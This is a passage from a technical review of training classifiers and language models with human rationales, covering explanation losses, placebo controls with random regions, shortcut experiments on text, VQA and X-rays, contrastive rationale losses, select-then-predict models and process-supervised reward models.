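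Attention guidance still improved classification outside SST. Average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies, from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp and from 91.2 to 91.9 on IMDB, with almost no change on Amazon. Results on Movies varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ordinary training and 2.4 with guidance. From these figures, the gain on Movies is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, while the gain on Yelp is 2.4 times its standard error. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs generalising very badly, which Ferreira and colleagues suggest may be one of the method's real benefits.

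### Constrained training and its cost

Constrained training with rollout raised agreement on every explainer. Agreement for DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and it increased throughout the network's layers. DecompX and ALTI are not fully independent of rollout, because all three use attention weights. Input times gradient does not use those weights directly, so its rise from 50.7 to 67.6 is better evidence that the network had come to rely more on the marked words.

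However, the constrained networks classified worse. With rollout, F1 fell by more than three points on SST and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other collections. With input times gradient, average F1 on Movies fell to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points across runs.

The losses with input times gradient grew with review length, from 2.8 points on SST to 3.9 on Amazon, 5.4 on Yelp, 7.9 on IMDB and 15.2 on Movies. On the 50 short Yelp reviews, the constrained networks did slightly better than the ordinary ones. The constraint may therefore transfer badly from single sentences to long texts, but 50 reviews are too few to be sure.

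### Two separate claims

The usual argument for explanation losses is that they make a network rely more on what people marked, and that this reliance makes the network generalise better.

Joint training with attention gives little support to either claim. Generalisation improved a little, but reliance showed hardly any sign of change, so the improvement probably had another cause. Constrained training with attention is also evidence against a link. It raised agreement on the guided explainer further, to 87.6, but the gain on Movies disappeared. Ferreira and colleagues list this setting among those that help out-of-domain classification, but in their results it performs the same as ordinary training or slightly worse.

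Constrained training with rollout supports the first claim, at least on SST. It shows that an explanation loss can change what a network relies on if the explainer covers the whole network and the loss is low enough. Generalisation did not improve, which counts against the second claim but doesn't show that relying on the marked words is harmful. The rollout networks also did worse on SST itself, so the strict limit may have damaged them in general, and a looser one might have worked better.

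The evidence that reliance changed is also weaker on Movies than on SST. After constrained training with rollout, agreement on Movies rose only from 58.1 to 59.3 for input times gradient and from 70.0 to 71.1 for top-layer attention. When input times gradient was the guided explainer, agreement for top-layer attention fell to 56.7. The networks with the worst F1 on Movies may not have relied on plausible words at all.

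Ferreira and colleagues also tried to predict which training runs would generalise well. Neither F1 on SST nor agreement with the rationales on SST predicted F1 on Movies, and agreement with the rationales on Movies was no better a predictor. A developer without labelled out-of-domain data therefore has no good way to choose between runs.

Their study covers one pretrained model and one task. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not test any. The independent explainers are also imperfect. ALTI and DecompX did best when the team kept or removed the highest-scoring words and measured the effect on the prediction, but the team ran these tests on the ordinary classifier, not the guided networks. The results come from ordinary sentiment data without a known shortcut, so they don't contradict the planted-shortcut experiments.

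### Irrelevant and random regions

The gain from joint training may have come from some general effect of the extra loss rather than from a change in what the model relies on. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this possibility in visual question answering (VQA), where a network answers questions about images.

Networks for this task often guess from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a network can do well on them without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes such guessing because, for each type of question, the distribution of answers differs between the training and test sets.

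Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both use the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the features of each image region. HINT penalises a network when these gradients rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most influential region affects wrong answers more than the correct one.

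Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with three kinds of wrong rationale. They inverted the human scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as important. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn for every pass over the data. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 (%) | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
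|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| New random regions in each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The same network without either method had 84.0% accuracy on the training set and 40.1% on the test set. Training with wrong rationales produced the whole gain, since test accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between the kinds of rationale and statistical tests found no significant difference. The networks also tended to get the same questions right. For HINT, the versions trained with human and wrong rationales were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of questions.

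Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the lower training accuracy. They argue that the extra losses disturb training enough to weaken the link the model learns between question types and common answers, which helps when that link no longer holds at test time. On VQAv2, where the link does hold, HINT with human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this explanation, they built a penalty that uses neither rationales nor an explainer. It adds a second classification loss in which every answer, including the correct one, has a target of zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about the same as with HINT and SCR.

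When networks trained with human rationales answered correctly, the region with the largest gradient was more often among the three most relevant. But this happened for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR, and training had acted on the same kind of gradient. The change did not affect test accuracy.

### Later controls with mixed results

Human rationales can also outperform random ones in a control experiment. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined an ordinary classification loss with four terms based on human marks. Two act on input gradients, and the other two train the network on inputs with either the unimportant or the important objects hidden.

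On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly, VisFIS raised out-of-domain accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, while random marks lowered it to 33.3%. The pattern was the same on two datasets of natural photographs. On one of them, GQA, accuracy was 31.8% with ordinary training, 34.9% with VisFIS and 29.9% with random marks.

Random marks are a poor placebo for this method because one term trains the network to be unsure when the marked objects are hidden, and with random marks the object that the question asks about may still be visible. A fairer comparison is a network trained without human marks to answer when random objects are hidden. It reached 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI, and VisFIS still led it by 4.7 points.

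Of the terms used alone, the one that aligns gradients with human marks helped most, raising accuracy to 41.6%. Ying and colleagues also tested the ranking losses of HINT and SCR, which reached at most 38.0%. The benefit therefore depends on how the loss compares the explanation with the rationale, and on whether the rationales are accurate.

Closer agreement with human marks does not explain the whole gain. The full VisFIS network agreed with them less (a rank correlation of 0.23) than the ordinary network did (0.29). Ying and colleagues also grouped four million predictions by how faithful their explanations were, which they measured by hiding or keeping the highest-scoring objects. For the most faithful explanations, predictions were right about 90% of the time when agreement with humans was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. For the least faithful ones, agreement was almost unrelated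 to accuracy. This correlation may have other causes, but it fits the view that plausibility is informative only when the explainer is faithful.

They also tried to predict out-of-domain accuracy from behavioural measures, such as whether answers stayed the same when unimportant objects changed. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone correlated with out-of-domain accuracy at 0.86, and adding these measures did not improve the prediction. Ferreira and colleagues had a similar difficulty choosing between training runs.

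Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that noisy inputs had hidden the benefit of human rationales. VQA networks usually receive a list of detected objects, and detectors make mistakes, so the region marked for a question about a cow may contain a vector that represents something else. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant visual information. The usual method of matching marks to objects by position also selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6 were relevant.

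They added the missing information to the training inputs and marked only objects whose content matched. They tested on out-of-domain questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. With the corrected inputs, ordinary training reached 62.5%, HINT 64.2%, SCR 64.3%, a loss on attention weights 66.2% and VisFIS 68.8%. With uncorrected inputs, HINT and the attention loss had done slightly worse than ordinary training, and SCR had done only 0.2 points better.

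These results suggest that random regions did as well as human ones in 2020 partly because the human marks often pointed at vectors without the relevant content. They don't establish this, because the main experiments used a different dataset. The corrections also need detailed annotations of every object, which few datasets have.

Controls with wrong rationales are also useful outside explanation losses. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested a language model trained to write a rationale along with its answer. The model was less robust with shuffled rationales than with the original ones on all but one test set for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

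### Better diagnosis without better heatmaps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the assumed link between better explanations and better generalisation. They asked whether networks that generalise better also have heatmaps closer to what experts mark. This was not a placebo test, because they did not train with random masks.

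They built two X-ray tasks with a shortcut. In one, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was which of two sources the image came from. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick ones from the other, and the test set reversed this. In the other, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Masks marked the central part of the image for the heart task and the signs of disease for the pneumonia one.

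They compared several ways of using the masks, including the Ross loss. Like the Ross loss, GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, but it uses the gradients of the difference between the two classes' logits. ActDiff, which needs no explainer, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the shuffled and original images. The table gives the diagnostic AUC on the test set and the overlap between heatmap and mask, which is 1 for a perfect match. The heatmaps come from integrated gradients or from occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time and records the change in the logits.

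| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap (integrated gradients) | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap (integrated gradients) | Pneumonia, overlap (occlusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ross loss | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On the heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both diagnosis and heatmaps, including heatmaps from explainers not used in training. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 even though its heatmap overlap got worse. The ordinary network's AUC was far below chance because it relied on a shortcut, the direction of the X-ray, so ActDiff must have reduced that reliance. GradMask had the best overlap when measured with integrated gradients, but its AUC was no better than chance.

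Viviano and colleagues found a clear relationship between overlap and accuracy only on artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner. The direction of an X-ray, by contrast, affects the whole picture, including the area inside the mask, so a mask can't separate it from the signs of disease. They also point out that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and respond to similar patterns elsewhere, which would lower the overlap without reducing its accuracy.

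Masks could also hurt performance when there was no shortcut. ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia images without the correlation. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and very large differences between training and test data, so the lack of a relationship may not hold in general.

### Favourable results on unseen datasets

The best case for explanation losses on text comes from *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022). *ER-Test* trained BigBird-Base with every combination of three guided explainers and six ways of measuring the distance to the rationales. One explainer, a separate trained module, often gave worse results than ordinary training. Accuracy on SST was about the same for every combination, but many combinations did better on other datasets.

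In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on Movies rose from 89.8% to 96.2% with top-layer attention and mean absolute error as the distance, and to 95.5% with input times gradient. Ferreira and colleagues later used the same type of model, training data and distance, but F1 on Movies rose by 2.1 points with attention and 0.1 with input times gradient. Other details of training may differ, but the number of runs probably matters a lot. Joshi and colleagues used three runs, and the standard deviation on Movies with ordinary training was 6.8 points, so a single bad run could have caused much of the difference.

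They also tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task that Ferreira and colleagues did not test. They trained on the e-SNLI dataset and tested on MNLI. With input times gradient, five of the six distances raised F1 from 46.2 to between 52 and 55. The gain was larger than on sentiment, and a global explainer did better than attention on this task.

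Their contrast sets come closer to testing what a network relies on. Annotators edit film reviews so that the correct label changes, and a network scores only if it labels both versions correctly. The share of pairs labelled correctly rose from 73.9% to 81.3% with attention and to 81.5% with input times gradient. Some of this reflects higher accuracy on the unedited reviews, which rose from 88.4% to about 91%, but the networks also seem to have responded better to the words that determine the label. Results on contrast sets for the sentence-pair task improved little.

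General word lists worked about as well as rationales for individual reviews, and they require much less annotation. Joshi and colleagues marked every word that appeared in two published lists of sentiment words. With input times gradient as the explanation method, accuracy on Movies was 95.8%. It is unclear how much the details of a rationale matter, because these comparisons are with networks trained without an explanation loss. Training with randomly chosen words would help to separate the effect of the marked words from a general regularising effect.

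More recent evidence is mixed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters with a loss on last-layer attention, on 14 versions of six text datasets. Average F1 improved on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across three runs on 5 versions for BERT, 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, a total of 10 out of 56 combinations of model and dataset version.

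The clearest success was BERT on recognising arguments, where F1 rose by 14% when the test topics differed from the training topics and by 1% when they were the same. None of the other three models improved on the new topics. Kamp and colleagues trained with the kind of local explainer that had changed only the top layer in the earlier experiments, so the gain in F1 doesn't show that BERT relied more on the marked words.

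They also tested whether the loss helps most when the rationale contains most of the evidence. For each text, they compared the model's confidence in the correct label on the full text with its confidence on the rationale alone. Where the loss had helped most, three of the four models gained their extra correct answers mainly on texts where removing the unmarked words lowered confidence a lot. The unmarked words in those texts were therefore useful evidence, which may be one reason forcing a network to follow the rationales very closely makes it less accurate.

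## Using rationales without putting the explainer in the loss

Many difficulties with explanation losses arise because training acts on an explainer's scores. A developer can instead use rationales to make new training inputs and apply a loss to the model's output on them. Zaidan and colleagues did this in 2007 by deleting rationales from film reviews, and CREX includes a similar loss term alongside its penalties on scores.

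### Training on the rationale text

Resck and colleagues train a classifier on whole texts and also on fragments of them. One fragment of each text is its human rationale, and the others are random words from the same text. They call the loss on these fragments the contrastive rationale loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rat}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{g_{y_i}(\dot x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{g_{y_i}(\tilde x_{i,j})}}$$

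The invented review "Saw it Friday, great movie" illustrates each part:

- $g_{y_i}$ is the logit of the correct class $y_i$, here the logit for "positive".
- The numerator contains the rationale $\dot x_i$, so training raises the positive logit for the fragment "great movie".
- The denominator contains $m$ fragments $\tilde x_{i,j}$, which are the rationale and $m-1$ random ones, so training lowers the positive logit for a fragment such as "Saw Friday".
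- The logarithm turns the ratio into a loss, which is close to zero when "great movie" has a much higher logit than the random fragments.
- $N$ is the number of training texts, so the loss is an average over reviews like this one.

Suppose the positive logit is 3 for "great movie", 1 for "Saw Friday" and 2 for "it movie". The loss for this review is then 0.41. If the classifier has learned the Friday shortcut, so that "Saw Friday" also gets a logit of 3, the loss rises to 0.86.

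An ordinary classification loss compares the logits of different classes for one text, while this one compares the logits of one class for different fragments. It can't teach a classifier to choose between classes, so Resck and colleagues combine the two:

$$w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rat}}(\theta), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The choice of weights determines which classifier has the lowest total loss. Suppose three classifiers have classification losses of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.45, and rationale losses of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The first has the lowest total when $w_1 = 0.95$, the second when $w_1 = 0.5$, and the third when $w_1 = 0.2$. All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available classifier is at least as good on both losses and better on one. A fourth classifier with losses of 0.46 and 0.65 would never have the lowest total, because the second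 is better on both.

Resck and colleagues used a solver, NISE, to choose weights that spread the classifiers along this frontier, then picked a compromise by judgement. The solver requires convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum. To meet this condition, they froze the language models and trained only the final classification layer.

### Measuring the trade-off

After training, Resck and colleagues explained the predictions with LIME and with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the words. They measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reaches 100% when every rationale word scores higher than every word outside the rationale.

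They also used two common measures of faithfulness. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class for text $x$, and $r$ contains the words with the highest scores, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.95 for the whole review, 0.60 without "great movie" and 0.90 for "great movie" alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.35, so the prediction depended a lot on those words. Sufficiency is 0.05, so the words were almost enough by themselves. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both, and average each measure over several lengths of $r$, from 1% to 50% of the words.

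The table shows changes relative to ordinary training, with LIME as the explainer. HateXplain contains social media posts labelled as normal or hate speech, and the tweets are labelled as positive or negative. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small language models. The TF-IDF classifier is a logistic regression on word counts weighted to emphasize rare words.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency, sign reversed | Comprehensiveness |
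|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, DistilBERT | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain, BERT-Mini | −0.8 | +2.5 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain, TF-IDF | −9.4 | +7.0 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews, BERT-Mini | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews, TF-IDF | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.1 | +1.3 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
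| Tweets, BERT-Mini | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets, TF-IDF | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Plausibility rose in every row, but usually only slightly. On HateXplain, about half of DistilBERT's explanations already matched the rationale perfectly, and the average gain on the rest was 3.3 points. Resck and colleagues chose these classifiers from plots of test results, so some of the smallest gains may come from that choice.

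The size of the gain also depends on the explainer. For the same DistilBERT classifier on tweets, plausibility rose by 1.3 points when measured with LIME and by 4.8 with SHAP. For BERT-Large on HateXplain, the gains were 2.5 points with LIME and 8.8 with SHAP.

Resck and colleagues also compared their method with BERT-HateXplain, which applies an explanation loss to the attention weights of BERT's last layer. The comparison used a version of the data with a third class, "offensive".

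| | Accuracy (%) | Plausibility (%) | Sufficiency, sign reversed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-HateXplain | 67.5 | 72.0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Resck and colleagues | 66.5 | 73.0 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Leaving the explainer out of the loss therefore made little difference to accuracy or plausibility. The clearest difference was in comprehensiveness, where the attention loss did better. Each row is one classifier, also picked by judgement, so differences of one point may not be reliable.

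Resck and colleagues took the DistilBERT classifier trained on HateXplain and tested it on HatEval, a collection of tweets with hate speech against specific groups. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on HatEval, although it had fallen by 0.8 on HateXplain. With another choice of weights, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on HatEval but fell by 3.6 on HateXplain.

### Whether the method avoids training the explainer

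The contrastive rationale loss depends only on the network's output, so training can't lower it by flattening the output's slope at the training examples or by moving computation to a layer the explainer doesn't use. Plausibility increased when measured with LIME and with SHAP, which are independent checks because neither was used in training.

But the rationale loss is computed only on fragments. A network could learn to give "great movie" a high positive logit and "Saw Friday" a low one, and still use "Friday" when it reads the whole review. The classification loss would reward this shortcut wherever it predicts the label. HateXplain posts average 24 words and their rationales only 3.4, so a network may be able to treat fragments and full posts differently.

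LIME would not necessarily expose this, because it calculates its scores from predictions on texts with words randomly removed. If training changes how the network handles incomplete texts, LIME's scores can change even if the network classifies complete texts as before. The explainer's scores could therefore improve without a change in reliance, the outcome Resck and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their results don't show whether this happened.

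The faithfulness measures have the same weakness. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They did this by exploiting the incomplete texts that both measures use, which differ from the model's normal inputs. In the experiments by Resck and colleagues, sufficiency rose, but the loss trains for something close to sufficiency by rewarding high logits on rationales alone. Comprehensiveness, which the loss does not target, mostly fell slightly.

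Because the language model is frozen, training can change only the classification layer, which receives a single vector that already combines information from all the words. Training can give parts of that vector more or less weight, but it can't change how the lower layers combine "Friday" with "movie". Resck and colleagues say that changing a network's shortcuts requires updating most or all of its weights, and they leave that to future work.

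The TF-IDF result is better evidence of a real change. In a linear classifier, a word contributes much the same whether the input is a fragment or the whole text, so training can't easily change its effect in one without changing it in the other. On HateXplain, this classifier had the largest gain in plausibility and by far the largest loss of accuracy, as one would expect if it had stopped using useful words that annotators had not marked.

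For the language models, a more direct test would be to change an unmarked word in a complete text and see whether the prediction shifts less than it does with a model trained the ordinary way. Without this test, the claim that the method changes the decision depends on LIME and SHAP being faithful.

### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020; journal version 2021) raise the ethical objection to training for plausibility in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They point out that people explain things to teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame or persuade, among other purposes. Persuasion serves the person who gives the explanation. Someone who uses an AI system wants to understand how it reached a decision, and does not benefit from being persuaded that the decision was right.

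This matters most when the model is wrong, because a persuasive explanation makes the error harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. They conclude that an explanation should accurately convey the steps the model took, and that users should judge whether those steps are plausible.

Resck and colleagues reply that their training changes the decision, not the explainer. They also cite Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), who argue that if two explainers are equally correct, the one that agrees better with people may be preferable because it is easier to understand.

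The reply works only if the decision process changes. If a classifier still uses "Friday", an explanation that highlights "great movie" is misleading, whether or not an explainer was in the loss. The argument from Zhou and colleagues has a similar condition, since they compare explainers that are equally correct.

Even a model trained for faithfulness can give plausible explanations for its mistakes. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trained a system to highlight words and classify texts at the same time, with loss terms for plausibility, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The F1 score for overlap between its highlights and human rationales was 0.80 when its prediction was right and 0.70 when it was wrong. Sufficiency (lower is better here) was 0.05 for right predictions and 0.16 for wrong ones. The highlights on wrong predictions therefore still looked fairly human, but they were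 a poorer account of what produced those predictions.

### Changing the irrelevant parts of the input

A developer can also edit the parts of an input that people have marked as irrelevant and train the model to keep giving the same label. For the Friday review, the developer would add a copy that says "Tuesday" instead of "Friday" and keep the label "positive". Ross and colleagues rejected this approach in 2017 because someone has to define sensible changes.

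Heo and colleagues define the changes for images as limited alterations to the marked pixels. Their loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the others, and $\epsilon \odot m$ changes only the irrelevant pixels, each by at most $\kappa$. The maximum selects the change that harms the prediction most, and $\alpha$ weights this second term. If $\kappa$ is large enough to include the changes that matter, a network can't keep this loss low just by being insensitive to tiny changes.

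Heo and colleagues approximated the maximum with random changes, a gradient-based search or an upper bound, much as Ghitu and colleagues later did for gradients. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of images, averaged over three runs. The groups are the digits, healthy and infected leaves, and combinations of diagnosis and coloured patch for the skin photographs.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Digits with half-image decoys | Leaves | Skin photographs |
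|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Ross loss | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for a damaging change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Bound on all changes | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and Ross loss | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Bound and Ross loss | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Searching for damaging changes beat both explanation losses on all three datasets. The leaf result directly tests reliance on the background, because Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average colour. On the skin photographs, searching lowered accuracy on cancers to 71.7%, about half the drop caused by the Ross loss. CDEP may have done poorly because the network differed from the one Rieger and colleagues used.

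They also tested everyday photographs from Salient-ImageNet, whose annotations separate the object from misleading surroundings. Searching for damaging changes gave 93.8% accuracy, versus 88.3% for the Ross loss and 96.4% for ordinary training. It also made the network less sensitive to noise in the surroundings, relative to noise in the object, than the Ross loss did.

This approach works less well when many irrelevant features carry the same shortcut. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear regression trained with random changes to the irrelevant features. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, and one relevant feature equals it plus noise of variance $1/K$. The regression gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$ and the irrelevant ones a combined weight of $D/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$ and $D = 90$, nine-tenths of the weight goes to the shortcut, because independent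 changes to 90 features largely cancel out and their average stays close to the correct answer. In the decoy images, half of all pixels carry the shortcut, which may be why editing alone recovered only part of the accuracy. Adding the Ross loss helped most on these images.

Text is harder to edit because a small numerical change to a word rarely produces another word. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) tested replacing some of the words annotators had marked, or some of the unmarked ones, with random words during training. If annotators mark the real causes of a label, noise in the marked words should make a model generalise worse, and noise in the unmarked words should make it generalise better. But random replacements also produce ungrammatical text.

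*Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) uses replacements that keep the text more natural. The method finds the training text most similar to the one it is editing, and takes from it the word closest in meaning to the shortcut word. If that word belongs to a rationale, the method takes the next closest. For example, "Friday" might become "Saturday" but not "great". However, a replacement that is too similar could carry the same shortcut.

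### Selecting words before predicting

A select-then-predict model has a selector $g$, which takes the whole text as input and chooses some of its words, and a predictor $f$, which classifies the text using only those words. If the selector passes on only "great movie", the predictor doesn't receive "Friday". The selection is therefore part of the model's computation, whereas a post-hoc explainer has no influence on the prediction.

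Developers can train the selector on human rationales. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, start from the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sel}}(e_i, \hat e_i)$$

where $L$ is the number of words, $e_i$ is 1 if a person marked word $i$, $\hat e_i$ is the selector's choice, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sel}}$ penalises a mismatch. This loss still compares an explanation with a rationale, but changing the selection also changes what the predictor receives.

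They tested it on questions about short passages (MultiRC), factual claims (FEVER) and pairs of sentences (E-SNLI).

| Accuracy (%) | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Selection trained on rationales | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best variant | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The basic version lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best variants came from trying 36 to 72 settings on each dataset, and the gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. All three variants also lost the design's main guarantee, because they tagged words as important or unimportant but let the predictor read all of them, so it could still use a shortcut outside the selection.

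Carton and colleagues also examined how accurately the words must be selected for a rationale to help. When they gave BERT only the human rationales on MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. The advantage disappeared once they dropped about 40% of the rationale words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. About a quarter of the rationales led BERT to a wrong answer, including some where it would have been right with the full text.

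Rationales can also leak the label. In E-SNLI, annotators received different marking instructions for each label. For example, if the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, they could mark words only in the second. A model can therefore learn to infer the label from the position of the marks. Carton and colleagues trained BERT on human rationales, and its accuracy on human rationales was then close to 100%, probably because of this leakage.

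A selector can create a similar code during training. For example, it might select words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could learn to use the position and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the selected positions carried enough information for this by training a separate classifier on them, without the words. When the selector and predictor were trained together, the classifier correctly predicted the model's decision for 69% of IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%. For FRESH, which trains the two parts separately, the figure was 54%. They caution that this does not prove that the predictors used the patterns.

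The selector can also make the decision itself, for a reason that the highlight doesn't show. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review by someone who found a film about Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but annotators would never mark that word, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight matches the human rationale and is the predictor's only input, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction. Training the selector to match human rationales can therefore change only the explanation, just as training a separate explainer can.

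Better highlights did not improve generalisation in *REFER*, whose classification loss uses the full text. On E-SNLI, training with the plausibility and faithfulness loss terms raised the F1 score for overlap with human rationales from 0.25 to 0.79, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini then tested the system on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on simple cues such as shared words. Accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 67.1% to 66.1%, so there is no sign that the system relied less on those cues.

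Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order so that the selector cannot influence the decision. The model first predicts from the full text, then a selector looks for words that lead the same model to the same prediction on their own. The selected words are then certain to support the prediction, and accuracy does not drop. But this only guarantees that the words are sufficient for the prediction. In the Friday review, the selector could correctly pick "great movie" as enough for a positive prediction even if the model had relied mostly on "Friday".

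## Language models: written reasoning and internal features as training targets

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Developers can use this text as a training target in two ways. They can give the model approved reasoning and penalise it for assigning a low probability to each next word, or they can let the model write its own reasoning and have a grader reward steps that look right. The second method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

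Neither method guarantees that the text produces the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, treats the reasoning $c$ and the answer $a$ as two successive draws from the same model. With $x$ for the prompt, this is

$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

A language model's answer can depend on its written reasoning and also directly on the prompt. Suppose a model reads the review "Saw it Friday, great movie", writes "The reviewer calls the movie great" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. Changing "Friday" to "Tuesday" in the review while keeping the written reasoning fixed lowers the probability to 0.55. The answer still relies on the shortcut "Friday", even though the reasoning matches the human rationale.

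### Steps that help produce the answer

Training on approved steps has worked well in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions. Under outcome supervision, the reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, usually whether the final answer is right, so it learns to give high scores to flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Under process supervision, it learns from a label for each step. People supplied these step labels for the main dataset.

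For a controlled comparison, Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people to supply the labels. They trained smaller reward models on the same solutions and had each one pick the best of 500 attempts at a problem. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision at every dataset size, whether the outcome labels came from checking final answers or from the large reward model's judgement of the whole solution. The large model's outcome labels worked noticeably better than final-answer checks, which suggests that those checks did worse partly because they accepted solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

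*TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that the best process-supervised model scored 78.2% on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision. In these tests the reward model only chose among finished solutions, so its scores were not used to train the model that wrote them.

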